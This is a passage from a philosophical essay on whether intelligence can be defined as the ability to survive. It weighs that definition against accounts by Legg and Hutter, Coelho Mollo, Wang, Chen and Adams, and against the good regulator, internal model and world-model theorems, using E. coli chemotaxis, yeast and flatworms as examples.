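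The formula also leaves out the damage an environment can do to a real organism. Because *π* supplies an action whatever has happened before, nothing in the environment can break the agent. Death can only be a state of the environment in which the agent's actions stop making a difference. The molecules that make a bacterium's decisions, by contrast, are among the things those decisions have to keep intact.

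Legg and Hutter give an example in which the intelligent choice is fatal. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?" The player gets each note only by answering yes. By the 13th note, any intelligent player is answering yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck". For them, intelligence is about choosing the actions one would expect to succeed, given what one knows. The survival definition can agree if it treats intelligence as an ability, since the dim player has no ability that would help in other dangerous situations.

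### Coelho Mollo's four features

A formula that nobody can calculate isn't much help to someone who studies crows. The philosopher Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, offers a description that biologists, psychologists and computer scientists could all use. He isn't looking for a strict definition, because he doubts that intelligence has one. Instead he lists signs of intelligence that researchers can observe. On his account, an intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, often enough,

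- *general*: appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- *flexible*: changing appropriately when circumstances are new, changed or uncertain;
- *goal-directed*: appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- *adaptive*: changing appropriately in the light of the system's past dealings with the world.

"Adaptive" here means roughly that the system learns. For Ashby, by contrast, a fixed reflex that kept blood sugar within its limits was adaptive.

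"Often enough" rules out one or two successes better explained by luck. Coelho Mollo also excludes systems that do only one kind of task, such as recognizing objects in different scenes. He accepts that some cases will be borderline.

The forager that chooses by need shows how this definition differs from the survival definition. It adjusts to the coming weather, and its behaviour suits the goal of staying alive. But if its rule is innate and never changes, it doesn't learn, and one rule about two kinds of food is hardly general. Coelho Mollo would probably not call it intelligent, even though its rule kept a forager alive better than any other rule in the original example.

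### The survival definition against his five requirements

Coelho Mollo thinks that a useful notion of intelligence should meet five requirements, whatever its exact wording.

A definition of intelligence should not favour any species in advance. The survival definition largely meets this standard, as its defenders argue. It is hard to use for comparing species that face different dangers, but that difficulty doesn't favour any particular species.

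Neutrality about origin is a harder requirement for the survival definition to meet. Coelho Mollo wants a definition that favours neither evolved systems nor designed ones. The survival definition's wording is neutral, since a designed system could in principle make decisions that kept it in existence. But natural selection tends to produce things that preserve themselves, while engineers usually build things to do some other job. A designed system could do that job superbly in thousands of situations and still count as having no intelligence. Coelho Mollo warns against taking biological systems as the standard, because researchers could then overlook forms of intelligence that are very unlike biological ones. I think the survival definition runs into this problem despite its neutral wording.

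He also wants to leave open what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligence. The survival definition easily allows this, since it applies to both a cell's proteins and an antelope's brain. Versions that add self-production would allow it less easily, because they require the system to be organized in a particular way.

The notion should also be *epistemically distinctive*, that is, it should help scientists explain something that their other concepts don't already cover. The survival definition has the most difficulty meeting this requirement.

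Finally, the notion should take account of how scientists already use the word, although it may refine that use. Of the seventy-odd definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, only Anastasi's mentions survival by name, though Warwick's comes close. More than a dozen others mention adapting or adjusting to surroundings or new situations, so the survival definition has some basis in the field. But a person can adapt to a new job without being in danger. Coelho Mollo's account meets this requirement better because he chose his four features from those that existing definitions mention most often.

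### Whether a very low degree of intelligence adds anything

Coelho Mollo considers a liberal view on which nearly all living things are intelligent, most of them to a low degree. He objects that scientists already have a word, "cognition", for what these organisms have in common. He favours a broad notion of cognition that might turn out to apply to plants, fungi and bacteria. If a bacterium is cognitive, he argues, saying that it also has very low intelligence adds little.

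A defender of the liberal view could add distinctions to separate what a bacterium does from what a crow does. Coelho Mollo replies that the liberal view would then differ from his own in little more than terminology. He therefore prefers a threshold, even a vague one, below which behaviour doesn't count as intelligent. The threshold doesn't exclude bacteria by definition, but they would have to show the four features often enough, and experiments would have to determine whether they do.

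The argument is especially awkward for people who think, as Maturana did, that cognition is the process by which a living thing maintains itself. If they also define intelligence by survival, they apply both words to the same organisms for much the same reason. Coelho Mollo himself doubts this view of cognition because it would make most of biology part of cognitive science.

However, the argument works better against a yes-or-no classification than against a measurement. Everything from ice to steam has a temperature, but people still learn more from the low temperature of a block of ice than that it is made of matter. Temperature is useful because it appears in many physical laws. Similarly, suppose that scrambling one bacterium's senses lowered its chance of surviving the day by 25 percentage points, while scrambling another's lowered it by 5. Calling both bacteria "cognitive" would not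 express this difference.

To be useful, though, the survival score would also have to predict something else, such as how well each bacterium copes with a poison it has never encountered. Chen reports Carnap's warning about some psychologists who defined quantities by exact descriptions of tests, hoping to find laws that connected the scores with other things. They found none, and the concepts were of no further use. A survival score could fail in the same way, especially since an organism that is good at avoiding one danger may be bad at avoiding another.

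### Adaptation and prediction

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", which sounds closer to survival. Such a system can process only so much at once, new tasks may arrive at any moment and need a timely answer, and it can't refuse a task just because it is unfamiliar.

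Although Wang uses the word "adapt", his view differs from the survival definition. Adaptation in his sense happens within one system's lifetime and depends on its experience, so what a species gains by evolution doesn't count. He also judges the attempt rather than the result, so a sensible adjustment to past experience is still intelligent, even though it may make things worse if the world then changes. Most importantly, he contrasts intelligence with instinct, which he describes as a constant ability. Bruiger's reflexes would therefore have no intelligence, even if they saved lives.

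Wang argues that intelligence works better than instinct in environments that change, but not too fast. In a fairly stable environment, instinct is simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, neither helps. Bruiger makes a similar point about when reflexes are useful, so the two seem to agree about the facts and disagree about which behaviour to call intelligent.

Wang also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether a definition of intelligence should include resource limits. Legg and Hutter call including them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. Defining intelligence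 by survival supports Wang's view, because an antelope that needed an hour to find the perfect escape route would be dead before it finished.

Other theories make prediction central. Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The definition includes benefit because prediction alone isn't enough. Two people may both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. A weather forecasting system also predicts rain, but most people wouldn't call it intelligent.

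If the benefit is staying alive, this comes close to the survival definition, but also requires the benefit to come from a prediction. The bacterium that prepares for darkness before the lights go out might meet this condition, if its clock counts as predicting. But Chen doesn't require the benefit to be survival, or even to go to the one who makes the prediction. Someone who works hard because it will give their family a better life can be acting intelligently even if they gain nothing themselves.

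### How Chen compares the definitions

Chen assesses six existing definitions qualitatively against Carnap's four criteria. The table summarizes the verdicts, with Chen's own proposal in the last row.

| Intelligence as | Similarity to the everyday concept | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Too narrow: excludes animals and infants | Generally good | Proven for humans, doubtful for machines | Poor |
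| Solving complex problems | Mixed: may reward narrow skill or a stronger body | Poor: "complex" is vague | Hard to test if nobody knows the answer | Excellent |
| Maximizing reward | Poor: may favour greed | Weakened: "reward" differs for humans and machines | Good in machine learning, poor for comparing machines with humans | Among the best |
| Adapting to the environment | Too broad: includes bacteria | Can be high | Limited: nobody can test every environment | Very good |
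| Learning efficiently | Poor: ranks children above adults | Doubtful: "learning" differs for humans and machines | Satisfactory | Poor: assumes unlimited data and computing |
| Predicting | Incomplete: leaves out action | Weakened: "prediction" differs for humans and machines | High | Excellent |
| Predicting and benefiting | Best | Better than prediction alone | High | Slightly lower |

Chen reports that Wang's definition was the most popular of nine in a 2018 survey of experts, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing with it. But popularity isn't one of Carnap's criteria, and Chen thinks definitions based on adaptation include far too much.

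Some of the verdicts are debatable. Chen argues that maximizing reward favours a greedy child who takes one marshmallow now over a patient child who waits for more. The objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up rewards over the whole future. In their playground slide example, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing up, and a large reward for sliding down. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, so the formula favours the patient agent. Chen discusses Legg and Hutter under adaptation, not reward.

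Chen doesn't assess the survival definition itself. Adaptation is the closest of the six definitions, and Chen explains it for living things as the pursuit of a survival advantage. But some of Chen's criticisms of adaptation would apply less to survival. Chen gives the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can withstand freezing and high pressure, as an example of something that adapts well without being intelligent. Under the survival definition, toughness alone doesn't count as intelligence. Chen also objects that adaptation is about responding to the present and undervalues planning, but survival can involve planning, as when a bird hides food for the winter. Whether an animal is still alive is also a more exact question than whether it is well adapted.

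Other criticisms would apply at least as strongly to the survival definition, which still counts bacteria as intelligent. Chen also asks why people sometimes consider self-sacrifice intelligent, which is harder to explain if intelligence has to sustain one's own existence. On these criteria, the survival definition would probably be more exact than the adaptation definition but no closer to the everyday concept. Whether it is more fruitful depends on whether survival scores predict anything else.

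### What makes a goal the system's own

The survival theorist objects that all these accounts take goals as given. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the rewards. Coelho Mollo refers to goals that a system "plausibly possesses" but doesn't explain what it takes to possess one. Bruiger would add that food rewards a dog only because the dog already needs to eat.

This can affect measurements as well as theory. Chen points out that a child who doesn't like marshmallows may do badly on a test that uses them as the reward. The child may be excellent at planning but not care about the reward. An experimenter couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of interest from the score alone.

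Legg and Hutter accept part of the objection. They write that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that humans interpret what happens to them internally, for example by feeling pain when they touch something hot. They agree that a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the environment would be more accurate. They include it in the environment for convenience. But they don't want to give the agent complete control of its rewards, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum all the time. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

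A separate goal system wouldn't settle whose goal an agent was pursuing, since an engineer could have written the goal. But the best reply is that one can measure skill without knowing whose goal it serves. A navigator who brings a ship safely through a storm is skilled whether she or the ship's owner chose the port. Legg and Hutter's formula averages over a huge number of goals, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them being the agent's own.

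The marshmallow problem can also be solved more simply, by finding out what the child does want. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whose definition is in Legg and Hutter's collection, judges intelligence by how good people are at getting what they want out of life in their own society and culture. This makes the person's own goals the standard without requiring survival to be one of them. A survival test can also confuse ability with interest. A dog that has lost its appetite may starve next to a full bowl even though it is as good at finding food as ever.

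Finding out what an animal wants is harder, because it can't say. If an antelope tries another path when its usual one is blocked, and stops searching when it reaches the river, that is good evidence that it wants water. But a guided missile also corrects its course, and many people would say that its goal belongs to the engineers. The survival theorist can explain the difference, because the antelope will die if it doesn't reach water, while the missile destroys itself by reaching its target. However, a mathematician's survival doesn't usually depend on proving a theorem, and it would be strange to conclude that the goal isn't hers. Survival may be one thing that makes a goal a system's own, but it can't be the only one.

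## Intelligence as the use of internal representations

The representational view explains some behaviour by internal states that stand for things the senses aren't detecting at the time. A thirsty antelope can set out for a river that is out of sight, and a mathematician can spend years studying objects that nobody has ever seen. On this view, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so a system could keep itself alive for years without any intelligence, and a person could be quite intelligent while giving no thought to survival.

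Most people who hold this view write about cognition, not intelligence. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, summarises their account of cognition as roughly computation over representations with "non-derived content". The content of a representation is what it is about. A fuel gauge has derived content, because its needle stands for the amount of fuel only because engineers built and labelled it that way. A person's belief that there is bread in the kitchen has non-derived content, because what it is about doesn't depend on anyone else's labels.

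One argument for the view is that a single representation can serve many purposes. In a letter printed in Inference's *Shining a Light on Cognition*, the philosopher Fred Adams writes that beliefs serve to represent how the world is, while intentions serve to do something about it. Someone can believe that it is raining without planning to do anything, and the same belief can later lead them to take an umbrella or bring in the washing.

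Representing facts and goals separately saves a lot of storage. Suppose an animal has to deal with ten facts, each of which may be true or false, and has ten possible goals. Storing a response for every case would take 10,240 entries (1,024 combinations of facts times ten goals). Storing the facts and goals separately would take only twenty, plus some way of working out what to do. If one fact changed, the animal could update one item and all its plans would change accordingly. It could also respond sensibly to a combination it had never met, which is probably the best reason to connect representation with intelligence.

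### Adams's three conditions

In *Cognition Wars* (2018), Adams argued that bacteria and plants aren't cognitive. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he requires a cognitive state to be about something, to present that thing under a particular aspect, and to be capable of being wrong.

The second condition is the hardest to grasp. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims recounts Adams's example of a person in a room that is getting warmer. The warming is the same event as the rise in the average kinetic energy of the air molecules, so when she senses one, she senses the other. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules, whereas a thermometer cannot register the warmth without also registering the motion.

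Representing something differs from merely indicating it because a representation can be wrong. Smoke indicates fire, but a machine at a concert can produce smoke without fire. A person who sees that smoke and believes that the stage is burning has a false belief, though the smoke itself isn't false.

Adams compared plants that fold their leaves in the cold with a garage door that stops when a sensor detects something in the way. Information drives both, but in his view neither thinks. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, reply that plants do much more than this. They report that roots and shoots can combine information about more than 20 features of their surroundings. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a flowering plant, turn during the night to face where the sun will rise, and they keep doing so for several days without sunlight.

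Adams agreed that anticipation sounds like a cognitive ability, but said that whether the leaves' turning counts as cognitive depends on the mechanism behind it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he confuses the behaviour with one explanation of it, and so assumes without argument that cognition requires representations. The objection is fair if Adams is denying that the plant anticipates sunrise. But he can accept that it does and still ask what mechanism is responsible, since an alarm clock set for dawn also goes off at the right time.

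### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) gave a well-known reason for asking how a system produces its behaviour. In his thought experiment, as Coelho Mollo recounts it, a machine handles every possible input only by looking up a sensible response in a gigantic table. Block concluded that the machine would behave just like an intelligent human without being intelligent.

If a questioner could choose from 1,000 remarks at each of ten turns, the table would have to cover 10³⁰ possible conversations. But if the machine is conceivable and isn't intelligent, no definition based only on behaviour or its results can be right.

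A hypothetical antelope has a table that lists, for every series of sensations it could have, the movement that gives it the best chance of staying alive. Its responses would depend on its surroundings, so they would count as decisions. If someone scrambled its senses, it would look up the wrong lines and probably die sooner, so it would also pass Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test for useful information. Under the survival definition, it would be at least as intelligent as any other antelope.

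Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine. He also expects his four signs of intelligence to fail in some contrived cases. A survival theorist can likewise accept such failures, because an explication doesn't have to match the everyday concept in every imaginable case.

Small look-up tables are possible, though. The hypothetical forager that picks safe food before a mild night and risky food before a cold one could work from a table with two entries. A survival theorist has to count this as some intelligence, just as Bruiger counts reflexes, while someone who sides with Block would say the forager has none.

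The impossibility of very large tables does help the survival theorist in another way. A real animal that copes with a huge variety of dangers can't store a separate response to each, so it must produce its responses in some more compact way. Wide-ranging success is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the animal uses more than a table.

### How *E. coli* finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test of whether staying alive requires internal representations, because biologists know in detail how it finds food. Reducing Suffering's *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms* quotes a passage saying that the bacterium can detect about fifty chemicals. Less than one part in ten million of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts it, is enough to change how it swims.

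The cell is only about two micrometres long, and it finds its way by comparing its surroundings now with those a few seconds ago, rather than by comparing conditions at its two ends. Its flagella, the long filaments that drive it, turn like propellers. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a *run*, which lasts about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. The cell can't steer towards food and can only change how soon it tumbles.

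1. Receptors in the membrane control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which moves to the motors and makes them more likely to reverse.
2. When an attractant such as aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. The cell tumbles less often and keeps going.
3. Two other enzymes add methyl groups (small clusters of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) to the receptors and remove them. Methyl groups make CheA more active, which counteracts the attractant. When CheA's activity falls, methyl groups build up until the activity returns to its usual level.
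4. Binding affects CheA within a fraction of a second, but methylation takes seconds or longer to catch up. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the concentration a short time ago.

CheA's activity depends on both binding and methylation, so it reflects the difference between the present concentration and the recent one. In a simplified model, the methylation level stores a past concentration, and each second this stored value moves halfway to the present concentration.

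| Second | Concentration now | Stored level | Difference | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Tumbles at its usual rate |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | +2 | Tumbles less |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | +3 | Tumbles less |
| 3 | 14 | 12.5 | +1.5 | Tumbles slightly less |
| 4 | 14 | 13.25 | +0.75 | Nearly back to its usual rate |
| 5 | 12 | 13.6 | −1.6 | Tumbles more |

The concentration is 12 at both second 1 and second 5, but the cell responds in opposite ways because it had come from poorer water at second 1 and from richer water at second 5. In real cells, most of the effect comes from longer runs in good directions. Many such runs carry the cell towards food, although no single turn is aimed at it.

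### A representation or only a cause

One can explain every tumble without saying that anything in the cell represents anything else. Attractant lowers CheA's activity, methyl groups raise it, and the motors respond to the resulting activity. The past concentration of attractant matters only because it affected the current number of methyl groups. On this description, the methylation level is one cause of the cell's behaviour, as is the temperature of the water.

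The stored methylation level would be a representation if it guided the cell *because* it matched the past concentration, and if it could be wrong. It seems to meet the first condition. The cell can compare present and past concentrations only because the stored level follows the concentration, and mutants that can't adjust their methylation are much worse at finding food. Natural selection presumably kept the mechanism because of this match. By contrast, the water's temperature affects the cell's chemistry but isn't there to help it swim.

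It is harder to explain how the stored level could be in error. Suppose an experimenter added methyl groups, so that the stored level was 14 when the concentration had been 10. If the cell then swam into a concentration of 12, it would tumble more, as if it were leaving food behind. To call this a false memory, one needs a standard for what the methylation level is supposed to match. Without one, a critic can say that the experimenter changed some molecules and they had their usual effects. The standard could come from natural selection or, as in Bechtel and Bich's account of norms, from the cell's need to maintain itself.

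Even with such a standard, it isn't clear what the state is about. *E. coli* also swims towards a modified form of aspartate that it can't use as food. The cell is mistaken if the state is about food, but right if it is about molecules that fit the receptor. Nothing in the cell seems to determine which, so the methylation level doesn't meet Adams's condition that a cognitive state present its object under an aspect. It could still be a representation in a weaker sense, as a state that stands for a past concentration, guides the cell because it does so, and can be wrong.

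### The good regulator theorem

The survival definition and the representational view would pick out much the same systems if nothing could keep itself alive without a model of its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that seems to show such a model is necessary, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In their setup, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator chooses a response *R*, and the two together produce an outcome *Z*. A regulator is good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimizing their entropy:

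$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Here *p(z)* is the probability of outcome *z*. For example, suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot, mild or cold, and a regulator can cool a house, heat it or do nothing. If the regulator always does nothing, there are three equally likely indoor temperatures and the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If the regulator cools the house in hot weather and heats it in cold weather, the indoor temperature can always be 20 degrees, and the entropy is zero.

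According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the original theorem assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly and that everything is deterministic. It proves that the simplest of the best regulators is a "homomorphic image" of the system. In the example, each kind of weather leads to one definite response, though two kinds may share a response.

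The good regulator theorem proves much less than the title of its original paper suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. If a house stayed at 20 degrees on a mild day whether its regulator did nothing or heated and cooled at once, a regulator could choose between the two at random. It would work just as well as one that always did nothing, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it because the weather wouldn't determine its response.

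In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the theorem is about models in any meaningful sense. The "model" is only a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule may assign the same action to all of them. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the best regulator does nothing, yet it would still count as a model of the weather under the theorem. The rule for the house is a look-up table with three lines, and Block thought a look-up table was not enough for intelligence.

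Low entropy doesn't mean that the essential variables are inside Ashby's limits. If a regulator kept the house at exactly minus 30, the entropy of the temperature would also be zero, and a dead rat's temperature is very predictable in a room with steady heating.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham (1976) proved a more specific result in control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines on target. It applies to a machine that is described by linear equations and disturbed by signals that follow a known type of pattern. If a controller removes the error completely in the long run, and still does so when the machine's properties change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

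Cruise control is a simple example. Suppose a car needs 10 extra units of throttle to hold its speed on a long hill. A controller that adds 2 units for each kilometre per hour of lost speed will settle at 5 kilometres per hour too slow, because the extra throttle would disappear without that error. A better controller sets the extra throttle by adding up the error over time. The total keeps rising until the car is back at the right speed, and then stays at 10. Because the total holds steady when the error is zero, it can reproduce any constant disturbance, which makes it the internal model the principle requires.

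*E. coli*'s methylation level works in much the same way. In the simplified model, the stored level rises each second by half the difference, making it a running total of past differences. The cell therefore returns to its usual rate of tumbling at any constant concentration of food. If the concentration kept rising by 2 each second, the difference would approach 4 and stay there. The cell models constant conditions but not steady increases, which is useful because the remaining difference keeps it swimming toward more food.

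This is a better reason than Conant and Ashby's for saying the cell contains a model, since the controller has to match how the disturbance behaves over time. But the model covers only that one pattern. The total in the cruise control could equally represent a hill, a headwind or a heavy load. And an engineer who knew the hill in advance and trusted the car not to change could set the throttle to 10 without any internal model.

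### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Animals can rarely observe their whole surroundings, so Virgo and colleagues proved a new theorem for agents with limited senses. In their setup, an agent and an environment affect each other step by step, and a *good set* contains the combined states in which things are going well. The agent is a good regulator if some group of combined states, *R*, lies inside the good set and the system never leaves *R* once it is there.

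Imagine a mussel that opens and closes by an internal clock while the tide comes in and goes out. It lives as long as it is open when the tide is in and closed when the tide is out. These two pairs form *R*, because each leads to the other. An observer can then define what the mussel "believes" in each of its states:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}$$

Here *x* is the state of the agent and *ψ(x)* is the set of environmental states that *R* pairs with *x*. When the mussel is open, it "believes" that the tide is in. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, much as a careful reasoner's would, though the agent may forget. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

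But some of these models are trivial. A pebble that survives both tides always "believes" that the tide is either in or out. Virgo and colleagues contrast a doorstop, their example of a trivial model, with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues turn up. They place many real systems between the two.

They also suggest that the good set might be all the states in which a system still exists. Anything that can exist indefinitely would then have a model, but so would the doorstop for as long as it lasted. The theorem therefore doesn't make the survival definition equivalent to a demanding representational view. To establish that equivalence, someone would have to specify how much a system's beliefs must vary with its state before they count as a real model.

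Virgo and colleagues say that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what counts as good and which *R* to use. This makes error partly a matter of interpretation. If someone moves the mussel to an aquarium without tides, one observer can say that it falsely believes the tide has gone out, while another can choose a new model in which the closed mussel has no false beliefs. Adams wanted there to be a fact about what a state means, so this theorem wouldn't satisfy him.

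### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must know if it can achieve many goals rather than just one. They define a *world model* as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The term has several other uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals can work out an approximate world model from its choices. Suppose a lever delivers food 30% of the time, and the agent has to choose between two bets on 50 pulls. It wins the first if food comes at most *k* times, and the second if it comes more than *k* times. The agent's first action shows which bet it is taking. A perfect agent picks the second bet when *k* is 14 or less and the first when *k* is 15 or more. An observer who sees the agent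 switch at 15 out of 50 can estimate the lever's probability as 30% without pulling it.

The general result is

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

*P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices. The agent can pursue goals of up to *n* steps, and *δ* is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If the true probability is 0.3 and a perfect agent can pursue goals of up to 101 steps, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.065. The model must become more accurate as the agent gets better or handles longer goals.

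Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can fully see the current state and get from any state to any other. They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The estimates improved as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. It also doesn't require the agent to be as general as the original theorem did.

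The theorem is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but it has little bearing on bacteria. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Staying alive takes many steps, but it can be a single fixed goal, and the theorem's proof depends on comparing what an agent does under different goals. A cell with one good routine for its usual surroundings may therefore survive without knowing what would happen if it did anything else. The theorem supports a link between models and *general* intelligence of the kind that Legg and Hutter describe.

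The theorem from Richens and colleagues doesn't answer Block's objection, though, because it relies only on what the agent does. It would apply equally to a look-up table that chose the right action for every goal. An observer could extract a world model from the table even though the table never used one to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it to plan.

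### A flatworm's pattern for a different body

Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Adams with an example in which a stored pattern does guide what an organism builds. When someone cuts a planarian flatworm, its cells normally rebuild one head and one tail. A pattern of voltage across the worm's tissues helps determine how many heads the cells make. Researchers can rewrite this pattern so that a worm with one head carries a pattern for two and grows two heads after its next injury.

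Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the pattern represents a body that doesn't yet exist, rather than just recording the present number of heads, because the pattern can differ from that number. They add that the link between the pattern and the anatomy is arbitrary, like the link between a word and its meaning, and that growing tissue can misread the pattern.

The flatworm is a stronger case than a garage door, because its pattern can last while nothing matches it, whereas the door's sensor responds only to what is there. But the pattern is closer to an instruction than to a belief. In the terms of Adams's letter, it is there to change the world, not to represent how the world is. If the tissue grows one head when the pattern specifies two, the tissue has failed to follow the pattern, which doesn't make the pattern false. A thermostat's dial can also specify a temperature that the room doesn't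 have, and few people would credit it with cognition for that reason.

The pattern doesn't clearly meet the condition about aspects either. One could describe it as a pattern for two heads or for a certain arrangement of tissue, and nothing the cells do seems to favour one description over the other. Chis-Ciure and Levin also judge claims about cognition by whether those claims lead to discoveries. This may be a good policy for a laboratory, but it doesn't really answer Adams's objection, which was to people who meant such claims literally.

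### Sims's continuum

Sims agrees with Adams that cognition requires states that are about something, but rejects the claim that it requires concepts. He points out that cognitive scientists study many abilities that don't need them. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a high ball by running so that it stays steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land.

Sims proposes a continuum instead. At the weak end, an organism's internal processes are directed at conditions it hasn't met yet and prepare it for them, at some immediate disadvantage to the organism. Human beliefs and plans, which people can think about without acting on them, are at the strong end. He hopes the continuum will let people who start from biology and those who start from human thought study the same capacity.

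Sims's main example is yeast. Some wild strains that live on glucose can also use another sugar, galactose, but they first have to make the necessary proteins, which takes energy. They start making them when glucose is running low, up to 3.8 hours before it is gone. If the glucose dips only briefly, the yeast prepares for a shortage that never comes, and Sims counts this as an inaccurate representation.

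A simple reflex doesn't count, because it responds only to what is present. The moon doesn't count either, because it has no internal conditions to keep stable, even though it slows down before it reaches the farthest point of its orbit. The made-up forager probably would count, since it chooses its food to suit a night that hasn't arrived and natural selection could have "learned" its rule. If so, even a two-line look-up table can have states that are about something in Sims's sense.

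Sims measures the complexity of a representation by how far into the future it reaches. By this measure alone, the yeast would outrank a person deciding how to cross a busy road. He accepts that a full account would need other measures, such as how an organism can combine its representations.

A more serious problem is that at the weak end, accuracy coincides with helping the organism to adapt. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whom Sims discusses, held that the conditions for perceiving accurately differ from the conditions for surviving. Suppose that when an animal hears rustling, there is a predator one time in twenty. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying loses the animal 100 units if the predator is there. Always running therefore loses 1 unit each time, while always staying loses 5 on average. If the state that makes the animal run means "predator", that state is false 95% of the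 time, even though always running loses less energy than always staying.

Sims could say that the state means "possible predator", which would make it accurate each time. But if one picks the meaning that makes a helpful state accurate, its accuracy can't explain why it helped. His continuum may well show how preparation for the future develops into planning, but it leaves out some of what Adams meant by "wrong".

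### What rich representations explain

Coelho Mollo finds it plausible that cognition involves representations, including the cognition behind automatic habits and perceptual biases that aren't intelligent. Having representations therefore can't be what sets intelligence apart.

On Coelho Mollo's account, intelligence depends on how an organism can use its internal representations. To behave in very general and flexible ways, it needs to store them, reuse them in new situations and combine them. Language is especially suited to this, since people can combine a limited number of words into an unlimited number of sentences. Coelho Mollo thinks the brain's representations may work in a similar way without being as orderly as a language. An animal that only has to find its way around or keep track of its companions might manage with map-like representations. Even simpler structures may be enough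 for less flexible behaviour.

He adds that representations are usually only part of the explanation, because bodies and surroundings also contribute. An antelope that follows a worn path to the river needs less of a mental map than one that crosses open ground. If both are equally likely to reach water whatever goes wrong on the way, they score the same under the survival definition. The second antelope could rank higher on a representational view, but only after someone found out what representations it used.

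## Whether the definition lets in too much

The survival definition judges a system by whether its decisions help it survive, not by how it makes them. Critics can therefore object that it counts unintelligent things as intelligent, or that it ranks things in the wrong order. Answering one objection doesn't necessarily answer the other, because a definition could exclude stones and thermostats and still rank bacteria above people.

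### Seven cases

How much the definition lets in depends largely on what a thing has to do to count as sustaining itself. To *persist*, it only has to last. To *maintain itself*, it has to keep up the conditions of its existence by its own activity. To be *adaptive* in Di Paolo's sense, it has to detect and counter a drift towards the limit of viability. The last test in the table, *flexible goal pursuit*, comes from the rival definitions, and the goals needn't include survival.

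| Case | Persists | Maintains itself | Adaptive | Pursues goals flexibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | While the wax lasts | Disputed | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| Virus | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Firm | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

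Everything in the table persists, and the stone does it best, so persistence is no use as a test of intelligence.

The survival definition excludes a candle flame, whether or not the flame counts as maintaining itself, because a flame doesn't make decisions. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, producing more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. Burning therefore maintains some of the conditions for burning, and one could call this self-maintenance, although the flame makes neither its wick nor its wax. But when a draught bends the flame or puts it out, the flame hasn't selected a response.

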